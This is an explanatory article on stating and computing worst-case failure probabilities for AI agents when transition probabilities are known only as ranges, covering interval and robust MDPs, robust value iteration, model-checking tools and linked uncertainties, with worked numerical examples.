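# Verifying AI behavior when the probabilities themselves are unknown

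## What does a probabilistic safety guarantee say?

A probabilistic safety guarantee is a claim that a system will do some specified bad thing with at most a stated probability. Engineers have long made such claims about bridges and aircraft. More recently, researchers have tried to make them about AI agents, which are systems in which a language model chooses actions (sending an email, deleting a file, steering a robot) and carries them out. Agents behave partly at random, so the same request can lead to different actions on different runs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, therefore recommends stating safety requirements in the form "the agent breaks a given rule with probability less than ε", where ε is some small number.

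A probabilistic safety guarantee bounds the failure probability, which is the chance that a system does a specified bad thing in a stated application, over a stated period or number of uses.

### What "1 task in 1,000" leaves open

Nobody can check or properly dispute the claim "this agent fails in at most 1 task in 1,000" until someone specifies several details it leaves out.

A probabilistic safety guarantee must specify, among other things, what counts as a failure. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot that turns on the stove to make dinner and then leaves to fetch a parcel. The safety rule is that the robot must not stay out of the kitchen for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on. This rule counts an eleven-minute absence as a failure even if nothing burns, but it doesn't count a fire in the ninth minute.

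The average failure rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose 99 tasks in 100 are routine and never go wrong, while the remaining one goes wrong a tenth of the time. A claim that the average failure rate is 1 in 1,000 is then exactly true, but a customer who brings only the harder tasks will see 1 failure in 10. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) makes the same point about medicine. A patient wants to know how reliable a test is in her own case, and an average over all patients may be of little use to her.

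A probabilistic guarantee also depends on the period it covers. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same system can look safe or dangerous depending on whether the event is "this interaction causes harm" or "some interaction causes harm during the year", because the chance accumulates over people and over time. An agent that does ten tasks a day, each with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, has about a 97% chance of at least one failure in a year if failures are independent. Without that assumption, the yearly chance could be anything from 0.1% (if every task fails in one year out of a thousand and none fail in the others) to 100%.

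Finally, a probabilistic guarantee has to specify the model that produced its number. Wang, Wei and colleagues record many runs of an agent, reduce each moment to a few yes-or-no facts (is the stove on, is the agent in the kitchen), and count how often one combination follows another. In their stove example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove came on next in 31 of them, so they estimate the probability of that step as 31/184, or about 16.85%. They also analyse how many runs are needed for the learned model to be close to the true one, but the monitor computes with the estimate as if it were the true probability.

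### Chance and lack of knowledge

That estimate involves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself and remains even when someone knows all the probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, including not knowing the right probabilities or the right model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A person may give each answer a 50% chance in both cases, but a dictionary can remove only the uncertainty about the word.

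Uncertainty about which of the agent's next thousand tasks will fail is aleatory. Uncertainty about whether its failure probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100 is epistemic, and more testing can reduce it. A single probability does not distinguish the two. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow an example from weather forecasting, in which a forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can offer 20% as a best guess based on little data.

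The line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the coin example suggests. Someone who knew the exact physical state of the coin could predict the toss better than chance, so, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues, the distinction is unambiguous only inside a chosen model. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) criticises machine learning researchers for attaching several different mathematical quantities to each word and then treating them as one. That criticism applies most to attempts to split a model's predictive uncertainty into two measured parts. Safety guarantees need a more modest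 distinction. Once someone has written down a model of how the agent moves from one situation to the next, the chance inside the model is aleatory, and doubt about the model's numbers or its form is epistemic.

Structural engineers have worked with this distinction for decades. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) find that engineering calculations still often mix the two kinds of uncertainty, although the theory is well understood. They argue that with incomplete data, an engineer can at best describe a failure probability by a set of values or a Bayesian distribution over values, not by a single number.

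### A guarantee from one model

The usual model for an agent that makes choices under chance is the Markov decision process (MDP). Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, define an MDP by a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, a function that gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action, and rewards, which are not needed here. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which may depend on the whole history so far and may be random. Fixing the policy leaves no choices, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state by chance alone.

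Now mark some states as failures and call that set F. A precise guarantee is a bound on the failure probability computed from one fully specified probability model. For an MDP called M and a policy called π, it reads:

P(M under π ever reaches F) ≤ ε

Suppose an agent is tidying a file store. If it acts without asking, then after each step it is still working with probability 0.9, has finished with probability 0.0999, and has deleted something it should have kept with probability 0.0001. Let x be the probability that it ever makes a bad deletion. This can happen on the next step, or the agent can still be working and face the same probability again, so x = 0.0001 + 0.9x. Solving this gives x = 0.001, which is the claimed 1 task in 1,000. Under a more careful policy, where the agent asks its user before each deletion, the step probabilities might be 0.95, 0.04998 and 0.00002, and the same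 calculation gives x = 0.0004.

Both results are exact, but they depend entirely on the input probabilities. If the true chance of a bad deletion is 0.0003 per step instead of 0.0001, and the chance of finishing is correspondingly lower, the first policy fails in 3 tasks per 1,000 and the guarantee is false. Telling those two step probabilities apart takes tens of thousands of observed steps. Suilen and colleagues describe precise knowledge of the transition probabilities as the core assumption of MDPs, and say it often cannot be met in practice. Interval MDPs relax this assumption by letting the probabilities vary between bounds, and robust MDPs let them vary within a set.

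For language-model agents, the states are hard to define as well as the probabilities. Dantas and colleagues note that such an agent picks each token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of about 100,000, so it has too many possible behaviours to check exhaustively. Any workable MDP is therefore a coarse summary, like the yes-or-no facts about the stove, and someone has to choose what it leaves out. Of the 38 studies in their review, only *ProbGuard* treated safety as a probability.

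### Sets of probabilities

When the evidence is consistent with more than one probability distribution, an analyst can keep all of them. A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that the set contains every weighted average of any two of its distributions, and "closed" means that it includes its own boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion.

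The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The upper probability of an event equals one minus the lower probability of its complement, because each distribution obeys p(X) = 1 − p(not X), so whichever one makes X most likely also makes "not X" least likely. A guarantee over a set is a bound on the failure probability that holds for every distribution in a stated set. It means that the upper probability of failure is at most ε, or equivalently that the lower probability of avoiding failure is at least 1 − ε.

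Suppose we know only that a coin's bias, b, its chance of landing heads, lies between 0.3 and 0.7. We toss the coin twice. Both tosses have the same bias, and given b they are independent. The chance of two heads is b², which lies between 0.09 and 0.49. The chance of at least one tail is 1 − b², which lies between 0.51 and 0.91. The chance of one head and one tail is 2b(1 − b), which has a much narrower range, from 0.42 when b is 0.3 or 0.7 to 0.50 when the coin is fair. Uncertainty about the bias therefore affects some probabilities much more than others.

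(Strictly, the two-toss distributions for the various biases do not form a convex set. Average the distributions for 0.3 and 0.7 in equal parts and two heads get probability 0.29, although each single toss comes up heads with probability 0.5; independent tosses would give 0.25. Adding all such averages makes a credal set and leaves the lower and upper probability of every event where they were, since an average cannot fall outside the values it averages. It does, however, admit distributions under which the tosses are no longer independent.)

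The idea of using a set of probability distributions instead of a single one is much older than AI. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended it from the 1970s on, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes the core of the case, that on some evidence "making a numerically determinate judgement would be unwarranted and arbitrary". Levi required the sets to be convex because someone torn between two distributions should not rule out compromises between them. A 1991 book by the statistician Peter Walley gave the theory its fullest treatment up to then and made "imprecise probability" the common name. Both insisted on distinguishing cases where a correct probability exists but nobody knows it, as with the coin, from cases where the evidence supports no single number. In the latter, the range is a complete statement of a reasonable opinion, and there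 is no true value within it to find. Many Bayesians answer that one prior distribution over the possible values can express either situation, and the dispute continues.

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests that an evaluator might report a range of 25% to 50%, instead of a single figure of 40%, for the chance that a model gives inaccurate information. The evaluator is then at least as confident that the information is inaccurate as they are that a fair coin will land heads twice in two tosses, and at most as confident as they are that it will land heads in one toss.

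### Three claims that sound alike

In a report, "at most 1 in 1,000" can mean that the failure probability is 0.001, that we are 95% confident it is below 0.001, or that it is at most 0.001 for every model in the set. These are different claims, and they can be wrong for different reasons.

A probability from one model, such as the 0.001 for the file store, follows from that model's numbers. If those numbers are wrong, the output does not show the error.

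A 95% confidence bound is calculated from data, and the 95% describes the procedure used to calculate it. For the 31 occasions out of 184 discussed earlier, standard methods give an upper confidence bound of about 22% on the probability of the step. If many teams each collected 184 new observations and applied the same method, about 95% of their bounds would lie above the true probability, provided that the observations were independent and all had the same chance of showing the step. The 22% bound itself either lies above the true probability or does not. Saying that there is a 95% chance that the true probability is below 22% also requires a prior distribution over its possible values.

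A bound over a set of models has no confidence level, such as 95%, of its own. If the coin's probability of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7, the chance of two heads in two flips is at most 0.49. The arithmetic doesn't show that the probability is in that range, and if it is actually 0.8, the chance of two heads is 0.64 and the bound fails. If the set comes from a 95% confidence procedure, the worst-case bound holds with 95% confidence, provided all of the procedure's assumptions hold.

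### Why rare AI failures raise the question

With plenty of data the difference between these claims hardly matters, because the range shrinks towards a point, but rare failures provide little data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention a self-driving car crash that killed its driver, the first such death after 130 million miles of testing. If fatal crashes happen at a constant rate per mile, a first one at 130 million miles gives a 95% confidence interval from one death per 35 million miles to one per 5 billion, a spread of more than a hundredfold. Even that estimate depends on a crash having happened, and *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* observes that some AI harms have not occurred yet or occur too seldom for anyone to measure their probability.

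A count of failures describes the version and the tasks that produced it, so applying it to the next version requires an assumption about how much has changed. Developers replace the underlying model, connect new tools and change the instructions, and users bring tasks that no tester tried. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for building AI systems around what they do not know, attributes most uncertainty in AI, including uncertainty about rare events, to too little data. It argues that more data can reduce this uncertainty, which holds for a system that does not change.

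For catastrophic risks, even the form of the model is in doubt. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that experts dispute both the structure of the scenarios and their key parameters, and that risk analyses mostly handle this by narrative discussion or by running several scenarios, without explicit probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (2025) takes up the economist Frank Knight's notion of uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them, and adds a worse condition, in which they cannot even list all the events that matter. Sets of probabilities suit something close to Knight's case, because an analyst can give a listed event a wide range of probabilities instead of inventing a single number. They don't help with an event that nobody listed, because every distribution in the set covers only the events on the same list.

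## How is a worst-case failure probability computed from ranges?

Suppose an AI agent works through a task in steps. After each step it has finished, failed, or run into a warning, meaning that something has gone wrong but has not yet done any harm. From the warning it may still recover and go back to work. Its developers can't say exactly how likely each of these moves is, but they can defend a range for each, along with a best estimate:

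| From | To | Range | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Done | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Work | Warning | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Work | Fail | 0.001 to 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Warning | Fail | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Warning | Work | 0.70 to 0.95 | 0.85 |

Done and Fail are final. We want the chance that the agent ever fails, and we want a figure that holds wherever in these ranges the true probabilities lie. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

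### Interval MDPs and robust MDPs

The table describes an interval MDP, an MDP with a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability instead of a single value. A distribution over the next states is feasible if each probability lies within its bounds and the probabilities sum to 1. *IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024) requires the lower bounds for each state and action to sum to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1, since otherwise no feasible distribution exists. From Work, the lower bounds sum to 0.911 and the upper bounds to 1.08.

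The probabilities of the transitions from Work must add up to 1, which rules out some combinations of values that are each within bounds. For example, Done at 0.98, Warning at 0.01 and Fail at 0.001 add up to only 0.991. The feasible distributions form a flat region with five corners, and the best and worst cases for the agent both lie at corners.

Many definitions, including the one that Suilen and colleagues use, also forbid a lower bound of zero on any transition that might happen, because the answer can jump when a transition goes from impossible to barely possible. For example, suppose a process repeats the same step forever, with a fixed failure chance per step between 0 and 0.001. The process never fails if that chance is exactly 0, but it is certain to fail eventually if the chance is any higher.

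A robust MDP is more general. Its transition probabilities may come from a set of any shape, and we judge each policy by the worst member of that set. Some sets have no worst member. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) gives an example in which a process moves at each step to one end state with probability p, to another with probability p², and otherwise stays where it is. If the first end state is a failure, the chance of failure is 1/(1 + p) when p is positive. This approaches 1 as p shrinks, but at p = 0 the process never leaves its starting state and the chance drops to 0. Interval MDPs with positive lower bounds do not have this problem.

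Researchers have studied such models since at least 1973, when Satia and Lave confined the transition probabilities of an MDP to a polytope, a region with flat sides and finitely many corners. Givan, Leach and Dean (2000) worked out the special case of intervals in *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, and Wu and Koutsoukos (2008) extended their methods to the probability of reaching a given set of states, the form a failure probability takes. The general theory comes mainly from two 2005 papers developed in parallel, Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* and Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming*. Both papers were motivated by how sensitive the best policy can be to errors in the estimated probabilities.

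### The game between agent and nature

The calculation treats each step as three moves. The agent picks an action. An imagined opponent, called nature, then picks a feasible distribution for that state and action, and chance draws the next state from it. The agent tries to keep the probability of reaching Fail low, and nature tries to raise it. If π is the agent's policy and τ is nature's rule for picking distributions, the number we want is

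min over π of max over τ of P(the process ever reaches F under π and τ)

Nature describes a maximum over the models in the set and doesn't imply that the world is hostile. The agent chooses its policy before the maximum is taken, and this order matters because the agent must commit to one policy for every model in the set without learning which model is true. If the policy is already fixed, as when an auditor checks a finished system, only the maximum remains to be computed.

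Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, model a drone flying in wind. Weather data can supply probabilities for the wind, so they treat it as chance. They have no comparable data on how likely each mass between 0.75 and 1.25 kg is, so they leave the drone's mass to nature and look for a controller that works for every mass in that range.

The worst-case failure probabilities considered here are the same whether the transition probabilities are fixed once or can change at every visit to a state, provided that the set of allowed probabilities is rectangular. This means that the probabilities chosen for one state and action do not restrict those chosen for any other. Interval MDPs meet this condition by definition.

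### Value iteration, ordinary and robust

When the probabilities are known, the standard method is value iteration. It keeps a number V(s) for every state s, which is the current estimate of the chance of failing from there. Fail has the value 1 and Done has the value 0 throughout, and every other state starts at 0. Each round then updates the other states by the rule

V(s) ← min over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) × V(s′)

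For each available action a, each round averages the values of the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities, and then sets V(s) to the lowest of these averages. After n rounds, V(s) is the smallest chance of failing within n steps that any policy can achieve.

On the best estimates in our example, where the agent has only one action in each state, the first round gives Work the value 0.01 and Warning the value 0.15. The second round gives Work 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.15 = 0.016, because the agent can now also fail by way of a warning. Later rounds add the routes that pass through two or more warnings, and the value settles at 0.01656. As in the file-store example, the exact chance x of ever failing from Work solves a single equation,

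x = 0.01 + 0.04 × (0.15 + 0.85x)

which gives x = 0.016/0.966, or about 1.66%.

Robust value iteration changes one thing. Before taking the average, it lets nature choose the weights:

V(s) ← min over a of [ max over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × V(s′) ]

Here P(s, a) is the set of feasible distributions for that state and action. (Suilen and colleagues write the rule for an agent that maximises a reward, with nature minimising it. For failure probabilities the two swap roles.)

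The maximum in the middle is called the inner problem. A computer has to solve it for every state and action in every round, so the speed of the whole method depends on how quickly it can be solved. An early short version of Nilim and El Ghaoui's work, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, shows that the inner problem can be solved quickly for several useful kinds of set. Robustness then comes "at practically no extra computing cost", because guarding against the worst case in a process of N steps multiplies the computation only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of N and of the precision required.

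### Solving the inner problem for intervals

For intervals, sorting is enough:

1. Rank the possible next states by their current values, with the worst for the agent at the top.
2. Give every next state its lower bound. Whatever is still missing from a total of 1 is the budget.
3. Go down the ranking, raising each next state to its upper bound, until the budget runs out. The state at which it runs out gets whatever remains, and the states below it keep their lower bounds.

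The procedure is correct because shifting probability from a lower-value state to a higher-value one always raises the average. Once the highest-value states have as much probability as the ranges allow, no shift can raise it further. Sorting the states by value also avoids having to list every corner of the feasible region. The worst distribution always lies at one of these corners, but their number can grow exponentially with the number of next states.

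From Work, the next states rank from highest value to lowest as Fail (value 1), Warning and Done (value 0). Their lower bounds are 0.001, 0.01 and 0.90, which leaves 0.089 of probability to assign. Raising Fail to its upper bound of 0.02 uses 0.019, and the remaining 0.07 raises Warning to 0.08. The worst-case probabilities are therefore 0.02 for Fail, 0.08 for Warning and 0.90 for Done.

From Warning, the agent either fails, which has value 1, or goes back to Work, which has a much lower value. Nature therefore raises the failure probability to its limit of 0.30. The worst-case chance of ever failing from Work then satisfies

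x = 0.02 + 0.08 × (0.30 + 0.70x)

so x = 0.044/0.944, or about 4.66%. In this example the ranking stays the same in every round, which is why one equation is enough. In a larger model the ranking can change as the values change, and the computer has to sort again each time.

Reversing the ranking gives the best case. The budget of 0.089 goes to Done first, raising it by 0.08 to 0.98. The remaining 0.009 raises Warning to 0.019, and Fail stays at 0.001. The probability of moving from Warning directly to Fail is 0.05. The equation becomes x = 0.001 + 0.019 × (0.05 + 0.95x), which gives x of about 0.20%.

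So the agent's failure probability lies between about 0.20% and 4.66%, and both ends are attainable. The upper figure is the exact failure probability of an ordinary Markov chain with the probabilities 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 and 0.30, all of which the developers said were possible. No better calculation could lower this bound without narrowing the set of possible probabilities.

### Checking a 2% requirement

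Suppose a safety requirement allows the agent to fail in at most 2% of tasks. The agent passes on the best estimates, which give a failure probability of 1.66%. But some of the models the developers consider possible give a probability well above 2%, and others give one as low as 0.2%, so the developers have not established whether the agent meets the requirement.

The worst-case equation also shows what evidence would help. The chance of failing directly from Work can be as high as 0.02, which reaches the 2% limit before counting any failure that follows a warning. Testing the Warning state alone therefore cannot show that the agent meets the requirement. If further evidence lowered only the upper bound on direct failure, to 0.01, the worst case would fall to 3.60%. Lowering the upper bound on Warning to 0.04 as well would bring it to 2.26%. If the developers also showed that the agent fails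 after a warning at most 20% of the time, instead of 30%, the worst case would fall to 1.86%, which is within the limit.

### When the ranges change the best action

So far the agent has had no choices. Suppose that in the Warning state it can either continue on its own or escalate to a human. Escalating can also lead to failure, because the human may be slow or misread the situation, but the developers know more about this option. They put its failure probability between 0.15 and 0.20, with a best estimate of 0.17. If escalating does not lead to failure, the agent goes back to Work, as before.

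On the best estimates, escalating gives a failure probability of x = 0.01 + 0.04 × (0.17 + 0.83x), or about 1.74%. The worst case is x = 0.02 + 0.08 × (0.20 + 0.80x), or about 3.85%, and the best case is about 0.39%.

| Action after a warning | Best case | Best estimates | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.20% | 1.66% | 4.66% |
| Escalate | 0.39% | 1.74% | 3.85% |

Ordinary value iteration on the best estimates therefore picks continuing, and robust value iteration picks escalating. The two actions differ by 0.08 percentage points on the best estimates but by about 0.81 points in the worst case. Continuing has the better estimate but the wider range, and the robust calculation uses only the top of the range. It would still pick escalating if continuing had a best estimate of 0.06, as long as the upper bound stayed at 0.30. Neither action is shown to meet the 2% requirement.

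Robust policy iteration also reaches this answer. It starts with some policy, computes that policy's worst-case failure probability, and checks whether changing an action would lower it. If the starting policy is to continue after warnings, the worst-case probability of failing from Warning is about 33.3%. Escalating once and continuing after any later warnings would lower it to about 23.7%, so the method switches to escalating. The worst case under that policy is 23.1%. Continuing once and then escalating would raise it to 32.7%, so the method stops.

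In theory, the number of such switches can be exponential in the number of states. The experiments in *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) needed far fewer than the theoretical limit on benchmarks that include a stock-control problem and a grid with holes to fall into.

Sometimes actions tie in the worst case. If a third action had a failure range of 0.05 to 0.20, it would tie with escalating in the worst case and be at least as good in better cases. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports that PRISM, one of the main tools for these calculations, breaks such ties arbitrarily. In the tests, it kept the first worst-case optimal action it found, so the policy depended on the order in which the actions were listed. The paper proposes running value iteration a second time over only the policies that are optimal in the worst case, using the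 best probabilities in the ranges instead of the worst.

### Sets of other shapes

Intervals put a margin of error around each probability. Another common choice is to put one margin around the whole distribution, allowing every distribution whose absolute differences from the best estimate, summed over all next states, are at most d. The inner problem is again solved by sorting the next states. The worst-case distribution adds d/2 to the probability of the worst next state and takes the same amount from the others, starting with the best.

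The shape of the set can change the worst-case failure probability considerably. In our example, the smallest set of this kind that contains every distribution the intervals allow from Work has d = 0.10. Nature can then move 0.05 from Done to Fail, which gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.04 and 0.06. This makes direct failure up to three times as likely as the intervals allowed. If the agent continues after warnings and the range there is unchanged, the worst-case failure probability rises from 4.66% to about 7.4%.

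Intervals can be the worse choice when the sets come from data. In their early paper, Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that intervals may represent statistical uncertainty very poorly and lead to very conservative policies. They prefer sets that include every distribution under which the observed data would be reasonably likely. Those sets have curved boundaries and no finite list of corners, but the worst-case distribution can still be found by searching over a single variable.

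### When to stop

Value iteration as described so far starts at 0 and rises towards the answer, so stopping early underestimates the failure probability and makes the system look safer than it is. If the agent in our example continues after warnings, the worst-case value for Work is 4.40% after two rounds. Someone who stopped there would wrongly report that the agent meets a limit of 4.5%.

Many programs stop value iteration when the values hardly change from one round to the next. That rule can give a very wrong answer when failure is unlikely at any single step. Imagine a process that at each step fails with probability 1 in 10 million, finishes with the same probability, and otherwise keeps running. The probability that it eventually fails is one half. But the first round of value iteration raises the estimate from 0 to only 0.0000001, so a program that stops when the change is below 0.000001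 will stop there and report 0.0000001.

The cure is to run a second calculation from above, with the unsettled states starting at 1. The true answer always lies between the two results. For our agent, continuing after warnings, the bounds on the worst-case failure probability from Work close in quickly:

| Round | From below | From above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000% | 10.000% |
| 2 | 4.400% | 10.000% |
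| 3 | 4.512% | 4.960% |
| 4 | 4.646% | 4.960% |
| 5 | 4.653% | 4.678% |

An analyst who stops after five rounds can report 4.678% as a safe upper limit, although the exact value is 4.661%.

The calculation from above has its own problem, because it can get stuck above the true value. Suppose that the agent in Warning could also wait there forever without failing. The true failure probability from Warning is then 0. But waiting leaves the upper value unchanged, so that value falls only as far as the next best action takes it, and the two calculations never converge. A program has to find such loops before it starts calculating. Meggendorfer and colleagues merge each loop into a single state and delete the moves inside it. The algorithm in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) first finds the states whose value is certain to be 0 or 1 and fixes those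 values. It then keeps a lower and an upper value for every other state, and solves nature's inner problem separately for each of the two.

### What the tools can handle

People usually do these calculations with probabilistic model checkers, which are programs that answer questions about a Markov model, such as "what is the largest probability of ever reaching Fail?" The two best known, PRISM and Storm, both accept interval MDPs. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes Storm's support for intervals as in active development.

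Their example is a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven reaches the orchard. Four faces of the die stand for the four kinds of fruit, one lets the player pick any fruit, and one moves the raven. The model has about 22,500 states. With a fair die, the best strategy loses about 37% of the time. Volk and colleagues then let each face have any probability between 5/36 and 7/36, instead of exactly 6/36. By the sorting procedure, nature gives 7/36 to the three faces that are worst for the players at that moment and 5/36 to the other three. The players now lose about 57% of games in the worst case and 20% in the best. An error of one part in 36 on each face matters much more here than how well anyone plays. (Nature may load the die differently at every position in the game, which no real die could do, so the true worst case for a single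 biased die may be milder.)

The published tests give a rough idea of what sizes are practical:

| Tool | Sets it accepts | Size tested | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Intervals | 217,155 states | 40 seconds |
| IntervalMDP.jl | Intervals | Tens of millions of transitions | 372 seconds, or 30 on a graphics processor |
| Meggendorfer and colleagues' prototype | Intervals, other flat-sided sets, some curved sets | More than a million states | Under a minute |

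The times can't be used to rank the tools, because the models, machines and questions differ. Meggendorfer and colleagues' prototype took 88 seconds on the model with 217,155 states, about twice as long as PRISM, but it computed both lower and upper bounds, while PRISM stopped once its values settled. The two tools' results agreed on every model in that comparison. IntervalMDP.jl ran out of memory while loading the same models, and Meggendorfer and colleagues attribute this to its writing out every transition explicitly. Mathiesen and colleagues report that PRISM took 1,235 seconds on the largest of IntervalMDP.jl's own 35 test models, all run for 200 steps.

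*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) presents IMP, a small programming language in which a programmer can toss a coin whose bias is known only to lie within a range. One example program describes a robot that needs two successful moves to reach its goal, each with a success probability between 0.6 and 0.9. IMP computes the result for each combination of extreme values, which gives a probability between 0.36 and 0.81 that the robot arrives. The number of combinations doubles with each added unknown, from 4 for two unknowns to about a million for twenty. For larger programs, IMP can instead compute bounds in a single pass, though these may be wider than necessary.

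The models in these tests are mostly communication protocols, grid worlds and simplified control systems. A million states is plenty for a protocol but can only coarsely summarize a language-model agent. A worst-case bound covers only the behavior that fits that summary.

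## What if the unknown probabilities are linked?

Robust value iteration picks the worst probabilities for each state separately. In a real system, one hidden cause often affects many of those probabilities at once. If a language model tends to misread instructions that contain the word "not", that affects how often the agent makes a mistake, recovers after a warning, and notices its own mistakes on review. An analyst who doesn't know how strong this tendency is can give only a range for each probability, but the true values are linked.

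### Two checks by one reviewer

Suppose a harmful action does damage only if two checks both miss it. One person carries out both checks, so any minute spent on the first comes out of the second. The auditor doesn't know how the reviewer divides the time. The first check misses a harmful action with probability θ and the second with probability 0.5 − θ, where θ lies between 0.1 and 0.4. For a given θ the two misses are independent, so the chance that both checks miss is

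θ × (0.5 − θ)

This is highest at θ = 0.25, where it equals 0.0625, and it falls to 0.04 at both ends of the range.

An interval MDP of the same situation contains only a range of 0.1 to 0.4 for each check. Nature picks 0.4 for both, so the algorithm reports 0.16. No division of the reviewer's time produces that result, because θ would have to be 0.4 at the first check and 0.1 at the second.

The 0.16 is still a valid upper bound. If we plot the two miss probabilities against each other, the intervals allow every point in a square, but the link allows only the points on one diagonal. The square contains the diagonal, so the largest value over the square is at least as large as the largest value on the diagonal. The same argument applies to any set of models with linked probabilities, because ignoring the links only adds models. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An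 Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory*, calls the smallest rectangular set containing a linked set its rectangular extension.

A valid bound can still lead to a bad choice. Suppose the developers could replace both checks with an outside reviewer who misses 10% of harmful actions. Robust value iteration would pick the reviewer because its bound for the two checks is 16%, even though together they never miss more than 6.25%. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) warns that value iteration on a linked set solves the problem for a larger, rectangular set instead, and that the resulting policy is too conservative and may do poorly on new data.

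Checking only the extreme values of θ, which give the two most lopsided schedules, would instead understate the risk by more than a third. With intervals, the worst case always lies at a corner, but here both extremes give 0.04 and the worst case is in the middle.

A better method is to cut the range of θ into pieces and ignore the link only within each piece. Three equal pieces give bounds of 0.08, 0.09 and 0.08, so 0.09 holds for the whole range. Thirty pieces lower the bound to 0.065. Tools for parametric MDPs, in which several transitions can depend on the same unknown number, automate this method, which is called "parameter lifting". Each additional hidden cause multiplies the number of combinations to check, and five causes with thirty pieces each give about 24 million.

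(All these figures assume that, for a given θ, a miss by the first check tells us nothing about the second. If the same well-disguised actions tend to get past both, the chance of a double miss can reach 0.25, and even the 0.16 fails. The model must then use the second check's miss probability for actions that the first has already missed.)

### Links within a state and between states

The rectangular sets used so far, which have no links at all, are called "state-action rectangular" in full. They might suit a coding agent that can either run a test suite or ask its user a question. The developers use server logs to estimate how often the tests crash and a survey to estimate how often users answer wrongly, and neither estimate affects the other.

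In a state-rectangular set, the unknown probabilities for different actions in the same state can be linked, but those for different states cannot. Suppose an agent finds a file that looks like a duplicate and can delete it or keep it. It makes a mistake if it deletes an original or keeps a duplicate. Both error probabilities therefore depend on the unknown share of originals among such files, and a higher share makes deleting riskier and keeping safer.

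A non-rectangular set has links between different states, as with the two checks or the model that misreads "not".

Links between states can make the rectangular answer almost useless. Iyengar discusses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are blue or green in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball, first learns only whether it is green, then learns its exact color. The chance of red is one third whatever the mix. But a rectangular analysis gives a range from about 11% to 100%, because it allows one mix for the first announcement and another for the second. Red is certain if there are no green balls at the first step and no blue ones at the second, and its chance falls to 11% if there are no blue balls at the first step and no green ones at the second.

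### Does nature choose once or at every visit?

A hidden cause may stay fixed while the system runs, or it may drift. In the once-only version of the game, nature chooses all the transition probabilities before the start, while in the other version it can choose again whenever the process returns to a state.

Iyengar proved that both versions give the same worst case if the set is rectangular and the agent's policy is stationary, meaning that its choice depends only on the current state. His proof covers discounted rewards, which count for less the later they arrive. Suilen and colleagues report a similar result for the probability of reaching a given state in interval Markov chains. The two versions agree because fixing a stationary policy leaves nature with an MDP whose actions are the allowed distributions. At least one best policy in that MDP makes the same choice on every visit to a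 state, so nature gains nothing from being able to choose a different distribution on a later visit.

A language-model agent rarely meets the second condition, because what it does next depends on the whole conversation so far. An analyst can make the policy stationary by including the history in the state, so that "working, after two failed attempts" and "working, no failures yet" become separate states. But if the true probabilities never change, they are the same in both states, and the rectangular calculation ignores this link. The result is again a valid bound that may be too high.

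With linked probabilities, the two versions can differ even for a stationary policy. If the reviewer can redivide the time between the first check and the second, nature can use θ = 0.4 and then θ = 0.1, and the exact worst case becomes 0.16. Grand-Clément proves that, in general, a linked set has the same worst case as its rectangular extension when nature can choose again after seeing the current state and action.

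One of his examples shows how wide the gap can be when nature chooses without seeing the current state. An agent moves between two states and earns a reward whenever it stays where it is. At each step, nature can send the agent to the first state, the second, or a random mixture of the two, but its choice must be the same whichever state the agent is in. If nature must fix one mixture forever, the agent stays put at least half the time in the long run, but if nature can alternate between the two states, the agent moves at every step and earns nothing.

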